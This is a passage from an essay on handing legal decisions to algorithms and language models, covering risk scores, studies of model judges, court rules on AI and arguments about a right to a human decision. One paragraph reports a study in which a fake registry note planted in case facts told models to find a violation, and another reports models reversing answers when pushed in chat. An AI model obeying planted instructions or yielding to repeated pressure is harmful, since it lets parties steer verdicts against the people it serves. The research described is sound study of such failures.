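Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the model pick ten of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose better than the strict judge. This method doesn't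 require guessing any outcomes, but it can't test the release of people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites the study as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. The study supports that claim for a simulation in which the model's choice is final.

In real courts the benefits have been much smaller. Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases there and found that judges released slightly more people at first, then returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial rose a little. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that scores changed who got longer sentences but did not robustly reduce reoffending. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges a score in a random selection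 of cases. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it alone would have made them worse. This shows that a court cannot assume its own tool will match the results of the New York simulation, though it does not refute that simulation, because the Wisconsin tool was a simple points scale.

The Virginia judges were often lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. These decisions were errors if judged only as predictions, but sentencing is also partly about blame, and many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. Even if a program predicted perfectly, a court would still have to decide how much risk justifies prison and what else should count.

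### GPT-4o hears a war crimes appeal

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can make that second kind of decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to 31 American federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. If only the law matters, whether the defendant is sympathetic should have no effect.

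Sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and of law students who had taken the same test. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by a language model and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel would rule and told it to take sympathy into account, but GPT-4o still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

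The human result is fragile because the 31 judges were split across four versions, so only about eight read each one. Its meaning is also open to argument. Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from strict rules because they can tell when a rule would produce an injustice. But a defendant's likeability has little to do with whether he helped to commit a war crime, and an unlikeable defendant could reasonably call the judges biased.

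*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner reported another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still prefers human judges, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Comparing AI models to law students is less persuasive here than in the war crimes case, since a student who applies the right rule correctly has done better than a judge who misreads it. Neither experiment can show which decisions were wiser, because that would require an agreed answer to compare them with.

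### The same case twice

Language models can give different answers to the same legal question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares this to the conduct of James Shull, a judge whom Virginia's Supreme Court removed in 2007 after he had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarised 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models 20 times who should win each one. They used identical wording each time and the settings that should make the answers most predictable. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments.

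Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a harder test with newer models. They took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 models or settings acted as judge. A judge should listen to arguments without handing victory to whoever has the better lawyer, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate mattered:

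persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here two advocates argue n cases against each other and win m₁ and m₂ of them. They take sides at random, so if only the merits count, each should win about half and the result should be close to 0. If one wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. If one wins them all, it is 0.5. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 91 per cent of cases, depending on the judge.

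A low figure can mean that a model thinks for itself or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no difference in law:

| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 93% |
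| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 18% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5 nano had one of the lowest persuadability figures of all, apparently because it was close to guessing.

Some of these reversals are random. A model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time could contradict itself on up to 15 per cent of repeated questions (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the order of the arguments may have made no difference to Gemini. The same calculation gives 6 per cent for Claude, well below the 18 per cent observed. A court could run every case with the arguments in both orders and discard any answer that changes, though an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

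The model's answer also depends on how a judge consults it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the facts together with an argument against the side it had originally favoured, it changed its answer in 11 to 18 per cent of trials. When the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer, as in a chat, it changed its answer in 55 to 66 per cent. A judge therefore learns very little about a case by arguing with a chatbot until it agrees.

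### Wording, precedents and planted instructions

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a real insurance dispute about a trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means. He found the answers helpful, though they did not decide the case. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this use on 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 Americans had already judged. They asked 15 models each question in nine ways, for example by offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Such small changes could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models' answers matched people's only moderately at best. The models were mostly small ones that anyone can download, with GPT-4 for comparison, so current commercial models may be more consistent. But a lawyer who is allowed to choose the question can still try several wordings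 and show the court the one that helps his client.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether small open models follow the precedents they cite, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Reversing the outcome of the precedent changed the models' verdicts in 31 to 59 per cent of cases. Rewording the question changed them less often, in 14 to 23 per cent of cases, but it should not have changed them at all, because the law and facts stayed the same.

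The researchers also added to the facts a fake note from the court registry that told the models to find a violation. The models did so in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. They would have found a violation in many of those anyway, but the note changed the verdict in 19 to 41 per cent. That is alarming for a court, because the parties write most of what the judge reads.

Larger models do better on rules, though they still make mistakes when exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, a permit requirement might exempt small firms, except those handling explosives, unless they hold a military licence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested such rules and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got about 90 per cent of cases right under a set of spacecraft rules with three levels of exceptions, and GPT-5 mini 75 per cent. Six weeks later, the model offered under the name Opus 4.6 scored 98.5 per cent. Either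 the company had changed the model or the first measurement was unreliable. Both possibilities are a problem for a court, because a person who loses a case should be able to find out later what decided it.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people scored how comprehensive a model's reasoning was in 60 answers about European human rights cases. The scores were almost unrelated to whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08). The court could have been wrong in some of those cases, but readers still cannot use the quality of the reasoning to tell which predictions to trust.

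### What is reasonable?

Many legal standards depend on what is "reasonable", which is supposed to reflect how people live. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about such standards, including how many minutes a traffic stop should take, how many hours a 12-year-old may stay home alone, and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removing him. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one.

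The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less. Sometimes a model gave nearly the same number every time, which in effect turned a standard into a rule. The answers also tended to favour the government and companies, and came closest to those of white, male, older and better-educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive. They gave the models no facts about a particular case and told them not to reason, so a model that reads a full file might behave differently. The narrower spread matters more if courts rely widely on a model, because twelve copies of it will probably agree from the start about a traffic stop that twelve jurors might have to argue out.

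### How consistent are human judges?

These failures look worse when machines are compared with an ideal judge than with real judges. In a study Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported in 1974, 50 federal judges sentenced defendants from the same 20 files. The sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a large fine. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another.

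Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with the case. In a German experiment published in 2006, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. The more famous "hungry judge" study found that Israeli parole boards grew harsher as a meal break approached, but its evidence is weaker. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which could explain much of the pattern.

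Language models also show cognitive biases when judging legal cases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were modestly less prone than people to some biases, but more inclined to think someone morally better because he had been a victim. Results varied between models and between runs.

The hard appeals that Suttle and Lillis used allow one fair comparison between human judges and the models. In a two-to-one decision, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, so swapping one judge for another could change the result more often than reversing the order of the arguments did for any model in the table. But disagreement between two judges is different from one judge changing her mind because the other side spoke first, and the trials do not show how often human judges do that.

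Other judges on a panel or an appeal court can correct one judge's oddities. If every court used the same model, an appeal to another copy would correct few of its mistakes. However, researchers can run a model 10,000 times on test cases before it decides anything, which would be impractical with a human judge.

The comparison favours the models more clearly on routine questions. Lawfare describes a blinded study in which professors of contract law preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers in about 75 per cent of comparisons. They rated 3.5 per cent of the AI answers harmful, against nearly 40 per cent of one colleague's answers. However, the questions were common teaching examples and did not require judging whether a witness was credible.

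### What courts and arbitrators use

Most judges who use AI so far use it as an assistant. In a survey described in Northwestern's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60 per cent of the American federal judges who replied had used an AI tool for judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Judges who replied may be keener on AI than those who did not. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, adds that about a third allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy. In Judicature, the judge in a Texas voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence writes that such tools can help judges in several important ways.

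Arbitration can go further than courts in delegating decisions to machines, because the parties can agree to a procedure that a court could not impose. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary, then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The association trained the system partly on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

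This is a sensible place to start because the sums are limited, nobody's credibility is at stake and both parties are usually businesses. As with other reviewers, the human arbitrator's signature means more if they form a view before reading the draft.

A company called Arbitrus proposes to do without that safeguard. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their system performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the product, so the claim needs independent testing. They also expect private machine arbitration to gradually displace the public courts, helped by an American statute that makes arbitration agreements easy to enforce. Consent means less between a company and its customers or employees than between two builders, because the company can put the arbitration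 clause in standard terms that they never read.

China has built AI into its public courts more thoroughly than most countries. Its systems transcribe hearings, find similar cases and draft documents, and some warn judges when a proposed sentence is far from those in similar cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court ruled that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases and that its output may serve only as a reference. A warning can still influence judges who would have to explain to their superiors why they ignored it.

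Other authorities have set similar limits. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's district courts from using AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment. Interim guidance to American federal courts that month cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. An Italian law passed in September 2025 reserves for judges all decisions on how to interpret the law and assess facts and evidence. The EU's AI Act classifies software that helps courts interpret and apply the law as high-risk.

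All these rules prohibit a machine from making the decision, but that is hard to enforce. A judge who asks a chatbot which side should win and then writes the judgment herself may have delegated the most important part of her work without leaving any trace in the case file.

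## What would be wrong with delegation to a machine that made no mistakes?

Robodebt demanded money that people did not owe, and MiDAS accused honest claimants of fraud. Some lawyers and philosophers also have objections that would apply to software that never made an error. These objections concern two kinds of machine. One enforces a rule so well that nobody can break it. The other decides every case exactly as the law requires, so that no person has to decide anything.

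### Rules that nobody can break

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates people much as law does, which he summed up as "code is law". He listed four limits on what people can do: law, social norms, prices, and architecture, such as a wall or a locked door. Online, software is the architecture. For example, AOL's software limited each chat room to 23 people, so members could not gather there in a crowd to complain about the company, although no rule forbade it.

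The British law professor Roger Brownsword calls the deliberate use of such limits *technological management*. Brownsword and Harel, in *Law, liberty and technology*, describe how it changes what the public learns. If a rule forbids taking supermarket trolleys home, shoppers learn that they ought not to do it. A camera gives them a selfish reason to obey as well, which may crowd out the moral one. If the wheels lock at the edge of the car park, shoppers learn only that they cannot take the trolleys any further.

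Mireille Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, distinguishes devices that encourage people to comply from devices that force them to. A smart home can display the family's electricity use, or it can block the washing machine for the rest of the day. She does not think the second kind is always wrong, and she notes that there is always more than one way to fit a technology into people's lives. But she argues that in a democracy such devices need the same approval as laws, and that people must be able to contest what a device does in their own case. European law takes a similar approach to speeding. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 must have a system that detects the speed limit and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator, but the driver can override it.

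Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, explains that contesting matters because it lets a court disagree with both the parliament that passes a law and the officials who apply it, so neither has the last word on its meaning. A government that puts a law into self-executing software enacts, interprets and applies it in a single step. Suppose a by-law bans vehicles from a park. If a keeper turns away a woman in an electric wheelchair, a court can rule that "vehicle" does not include wheelchairs. If an automatic gate stays shut for anything with a motor, its programmer has already decided that it does. A better gate would let her in, but no gate can be programmed with the right answer to a question the law has not settled, such as whether electric scooters were vehicles in the year they first appeared.

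Brownsword thinks that a regulator who removes the choice to disobey is no longer using norms. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree that a norm guides someone only while they could realistically ignore it, but they think the norm has moved to other people. In Brownsword's example of golf carts that satellite positioning keeps on a set path, the rule now guides whoever controls the carts' settings instead of the golfers. Ződi and Bódig therefore doubt the legal theorist William Lucy's prediction of the "death of law", because the state can still regulate the owners and designers. They worry more about online platforms, where companies write most of the rules into their software and users rarely encounter the state. Courts also lose influence over how the law develops when nobody can break a rule and end up in front of a judge.

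### If nobody can disobey, does anybody obey?

The German legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, attacks two ideals that he considers false. One is a law so precise that it gives a single correct answer in every situation, and the other is control so complete that nobody deviates from the law. People have no right to break the law, he says, but the fact that they could do so distinguishes them from machines carrying out a program. His argument about control runs roughly like this:

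1. A person keeps a rule only if he understands what it requires and decides to comply.
2. He can decide to comply only if he could have done something else.
3. Perfect enforcement takes away the alternative.
4. Therefore, under perfect enforcement, people behave as the rule requires without keeping it.

The second step is doubtful. Jiang and Naumov borrowed their principle about alternatives from Harry Frankfurt, who attacked it in 1969. Suppose a woman has been drinking at a restaurant and takes a taxi home because she is afraid of killing someone. Unknown to her, her car has a lock that would have kept her from driving. She could not have driven drunk, but she still chose not to. Perfect enforcement leaves such people their choice, but makes it harder for others to tell them apart from people who comply only because they have to, like the unwilling wearer of Latour's seat belt.

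Günther also argues that people who never have to work out what a norm requires, or make themselves follow it, may lose the ability to do either. This argument does not depend on the second step. He borrows the term "moral atrophy" for this loss and thinks it would spread to politics, because citizens who have stopped judging their own conduct will also be worse at judging their laws. He offers no measurements to support this psychological prediction.

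Brownsword and Harel's point about civil disobedience is easier to check against history. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Her arrest set off a boycott that helped end segregation on the city's buses. If the bus company had enforced segregation with locking gates instead of a driver's orders, she would have had no order to refuse.

Brownsword and Harel add that frequent violations can reveal that a law is too burdensome. From 1974 the United States had a national speed limit of 55 mph. Huge numbers of drivers ignored it, and Congress repealed it in 1995. One can reply that strict enforcement would have ended it sooner. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get rid of bad laws than to enforce them strictly. That may be true of a law that annoys millions of voting motorists, but it is less likely to be true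 of the law in Montgomery, because Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting.

### Testing the argument on an alcohol lock

An ignition lock measures the alcohol in a driver's breath and keeps the engine from starting if there is too much. Courts in many countries order convicted drunk drivers to install one. In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require all new cars to have technology that would prevent drunk driving, but the agency missed its deadline of November 2024. Suppose every car had such a lock and it always measured correctly.

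Victims would gain a great deal. NHTSA counted about 12,400 deaths in 2023 in American crashes that involved a driver over the legal limit. Roughly six in ten of those killed in such crashes are the drunk drivers themselves, which leaves around 5,000 other people a year. The drunk driver loses only an option the law already denies him, and he can still take a taxi. Günther concedes that it would be hard to object in public to preventing this harm, and says the use of such devices is a question of degree.

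The lock also provides some evidence about moral atrophy. In 2011 Randy Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of convicted drivers and found that re-arrests for drunk driving were about two thirds lower while the lock was in the car. After it was removed, the drivers reoffended about as often as those who had never had one. They had apparently learned nothing from the lock, as Günther would expect, but it had not made them worse either. These drivers had already broken the law, so the studies do not show what would happen to people who had always controlled themselves.

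Civil disobedience hardly matters here, because people don't drive drunk as a protest. The better objections concern sober drivers, who would have to take the test despite doing nothing wrong. At ten seconds a test and two trips a day, each would spend about two hours a year on it, which is a small burden for saving thousands of lives. They might reasonably care more about who could see the readings.

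A correct measurement can also lead to the wrong result. A woman who has had three glasses of wine may need her car to escape a violent husband. In a case reported in 1992, an English court accepted such an excuse from a man who had driven off drunk because he was terrified of people chasing him. A judge can consider this excuse afterwards, but an alcohol lock would have kept the man in the car park with his pursuers. The lock therefore needs an emergency override, perhaps one that limits the car to 30 mph and alerts the police. Some drunk drivers would misuse the override, but the police alert would make it of little use to anyone who just wanted to get home unnoticed.

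The case for the lock is strong if it has an override. The argument from victims works because almost everyone accepts the rule, the harm is grave and exceptions are rare. The same argument would not justify a phone that blocked insulting messages. Victims would still gain something, but people disagree about what counts as an insult, and the phone would have to decide for them.

### A separate order for every driver

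The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that machines would soon issue *microdirectives*, orders tailored to one person at one moment. In an example that Günther quotes, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a limit of 51.2 mph at 3:27 on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The legislature would set only the aim, such as safe and uninterrupted traffic, and software would keep recalculating each driver's limit. Drivers would know exactly what the law required of them, as they do under a rule, and the limit would fit their circumstances, as a standard allows.

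Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat defend a similar idea, which they call personalised law, by comparing it with medicine. They argue that a nervous beginner and an expert should not have the same speed limit, just as a doctor does not give every patient the same dose. France, for instance, already has lower limits for new drivers on its faster roads.

But the French limits are public, and the same limit applies to everyone in the same position. Günther objects that with microdirectives each citizen would face the state alone, because nobody would know what it had ordered other people to do. Citizens could not compare their treatment or join together to complain. He also expects power to pass from parliaments to the executive, since working out what to do in particular cases is the executive's job. Microdirectives would also cause more practical problems. A parent deciding whether a child can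 cross the road relies on a limit that applies to every car, and a neighbour who saw a car go by at 45 mph could no longer tell whether it was speeding.

*AI and Microdirectives*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, points to software that copyright owners already use to scan the internet and send hundreds of millions of notices telling platforms and users to remove particular items or show that they are lawful. The example is imperfect because private companies send the notices, but it shows how quickly orders can outnumber the people able to dispute them. Schneier and Penney also cite research, some of it Penney's, showing that personal legal threats from an authority can make people less willing to speak or act freely. They would limit such enforcement to areas where this is unlikely, such as routine administration.

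Calling microdirectives perfect also hides a choice, because the two aims in "safe and uninterrupted" traffic conflict. Suppose that cutting everyone's speed by 2 mph would save ten lives a year in a region but add 20 million hours in total to drivers' journeys. A machine can calculate that saving each life takes two million hours, or about 230 years, of extra driving, but not whether that is too much. The legislature has to decide that before any microdirective can be correct, and legislatures usually avoid making such judgements openly.

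### Why might a perfect judge still have to be human?

Suppose that a machine decides legal disputes and always reaches the result that the law requires. Hearings are usually justified as a way to correct mistakes, which this machine never makes. There may still be a reason to listen to a tenant before evicting her, because a hearing treats her as someone whose account matters. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the American guarantee of due process. Under such a right, a machine could still make the first decision, and the tenant could then challenge it.

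Another argument is that the person who gives reasons for a decision should be answerable for them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims, including the analysis of whether to approve or deny each one. A human referee would review and sign each draft, and the work would take five minutes instead of three hours. Even if every draft were right, the referee would be signing reasoning she had not done. If a judge writes that illness excuses a tenant's late rent, the next sick tenant can cite that ruling to her, and she has to follow it or explain why not. People can test a machine for consistency, but they cannot hold it answerable by embarrassing it or voting it out.

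Vincent Chiao, whose work Brownsword and Harel discuss, thinks people exaggerate the problem of unintelligible machines, since humans are not good at explaining their decisions either. Brownsword and Harel suggested in 2019 that what matters is whether a machine can justify its decision, even if nobody can trace how the decision was produced. They compared a machine that cannot justify its decisions to brilliant rulers from another planet with whom nobody can communicate. Language models now write plausible justifications in seconds, so the remaining worry is that nobody takes responsibility for those justifications.

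Mercy is harder to automate. A father whose careless driving killed his own child deserves prison under the law, but a judge may decline to jail him because she thinks he has suffered enough. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that those who want to replace flawed humans with machines overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. A programmer could add an exception for bereaved parents, but it would then be part of the law and the father would be entitled to it, whereas mercy in the stricter sense is at the judge's discretion. That discretion often makes mercy unfair, because a judge is more likely to feel it for a defendant she likes.

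The argument from democratic authority does not depend on feeling. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describe a "non-delegable core" of government decisions in which a human must take part in the deciding itself, however good the machine is. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their reason is that authority must lead back to a person whom the public can punish, remove or overrule. They answer three objections:

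- Humans wrote the rules that the machine follows. But these are cases the rules did not foresee, so the authors never decided them.
- A second AI system could check the first. But that only lengthens the chain, and there is still no responsible person at the end of it.
- Machines can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. Engin and colleagues accept this, but say that it improves the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

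These replies show that someone must answer for the decision, but not quite that this person has to make it. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never sees, and she could answer for a machine's decisions too, provided that parliament could make her change or withdraw the machine. Engin and colleagues would reply that when a minister answers for a human decision, there is also an official who made it and can be dismissed. That is true, but whether it matters probably depends on how much the person affected by the decision stands to lose.

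### The case for the machine

A perfect machine would give two people with the same case the same result. An asylum applicant in Miami who was assigned one of the stricter judges gained nothing from the judge being human. Anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain to that applicant why having a human judge justified the unequal treatment.

A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer or wait a year may get no decision at all from a human court, whereas a machine could decide her case the same day for almost nothing. Levesque (2024) warns of "analog privilege", in which well-off people pay for human attention while everyone else gets automated approximations. This is a serious worry about today's systems, but a perfect machine would partly reverse it. The poor would get the correct answer, while the rich would pay for a person who would listen to them but might get it wrong.

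Aziz Huq, the best-known sceptic of a right to a human decision, considers four justifications for it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020): accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to treat people as individuals, and harm to others outside the case. He argues that none supports a general right, because human officials also make mistakes, give poor reasons and put people into crude categories, and the law can require a machine to accept evidence and explain its results. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his conclusion as a call for people to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

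Huq's argument is convincing against a right to a human decision in everything from parking permits to prison sentences. It is weaker against a narrower right, because a reason for requiring a human decision may fail for permits but still hold for prison sentences. Shany (2023) proposes testing the right against the grounds on which earlier new human rights won acceptance: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Political support could change if people grow used to machines.

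In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) starts from the European version of the right, in Article 22 of the GDPR, and concludes that it has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to use other means, alongside or instead of a human in the loop, to protect people's ability to act for themselves. The evidence on reviewers who approve whatever the software suggests supports his conclusion about accuracy. It is less clear that a right to a human decision must fail to protect dignity, because reviews by hurried people who never meet the claimant are weak evidence of what a real hearing could do.

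### Do people think a machine judge is fair?

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. The descriptions they read varied in whether the judge was a person or a machine, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. People rated the machine as less fair than the human judge, but a machine that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human judge who did neither.

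That comparison favours the machine, since a human judge can also listen and explain. The gap seemed to come mainly from participants' doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness, and less from a feeling that it would not let people speak or understand them. If so, much of the gap might disappear once people believed the machine made no mistakes.

How people view a machine's decisions also depends on the type of case. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 people, who recognised that a machine judge would be faster and cheaper but trusted a human one more. Their trust in the machine was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found a similar pattern in decisions at work. People thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring staff and judging their performance.

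All these participants read about invented cases and had nothing to lose, so the results may not predict how someone would feel after losing her home. A feeling of fairness also does not prove that a procedure is fair. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after it had been set. Their comments could not change anything, but these students still thought the procedure was fairer than students who had no say did. A court could raise its ratings in the same way, by letting people speak when nothing they said could affect the decision.

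### Which objections apply to every decision?

Some of these objections apply even when the stakes are low. Whether a machine ranks films or prison terms, someone has chosen its aims and how to weigh them, and the people affected should be able to find out who and argue for something different. That requires public settings and somebody with the power to change them, but not a person in each case. Moral atrophy, if it happens, would depend more on how many judgements people hand over than on how grave each one is. Engin and colleagues point out that small decisions can also add up. Millions of rankings of news stories can narrow what the public learns, even though no single ranking violates anyone's rights.

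Other objections apply only when the decision is backed by force. The freedom to disobey means little to someone who can use another film site, and mercy makes sense only if there is a penalty to spare someone. The demand for a human who hears the case and answers for the result is strongest for prison, deportation or the removal of a child. Engin and colleagues draw their line too widely if they mean it literally, because a parking fine is coercive too, and a car's emergency brake has to act before anyone could consult a person. The size of the loss, the time available to consult someone and consent all matter. Unlike two builders who choose a machine arbitrator, a tenant facing eviction has not agreed to do without a human decision.

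Even a machine that made no mistakes could make irreversible decisions under a law that people later find unjust. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with another man, which was a crime at the time. He received a posthumous pardon in 2013. A machine that made no mistakes about the law of 1952 would have convicted him too, along with every other man against whom there was enough evidence. The human court did not spare Turing, but police officers, juries and judges could refuse to apply such a law, and some men escaped prosecution because someone chose to ignore the offence.
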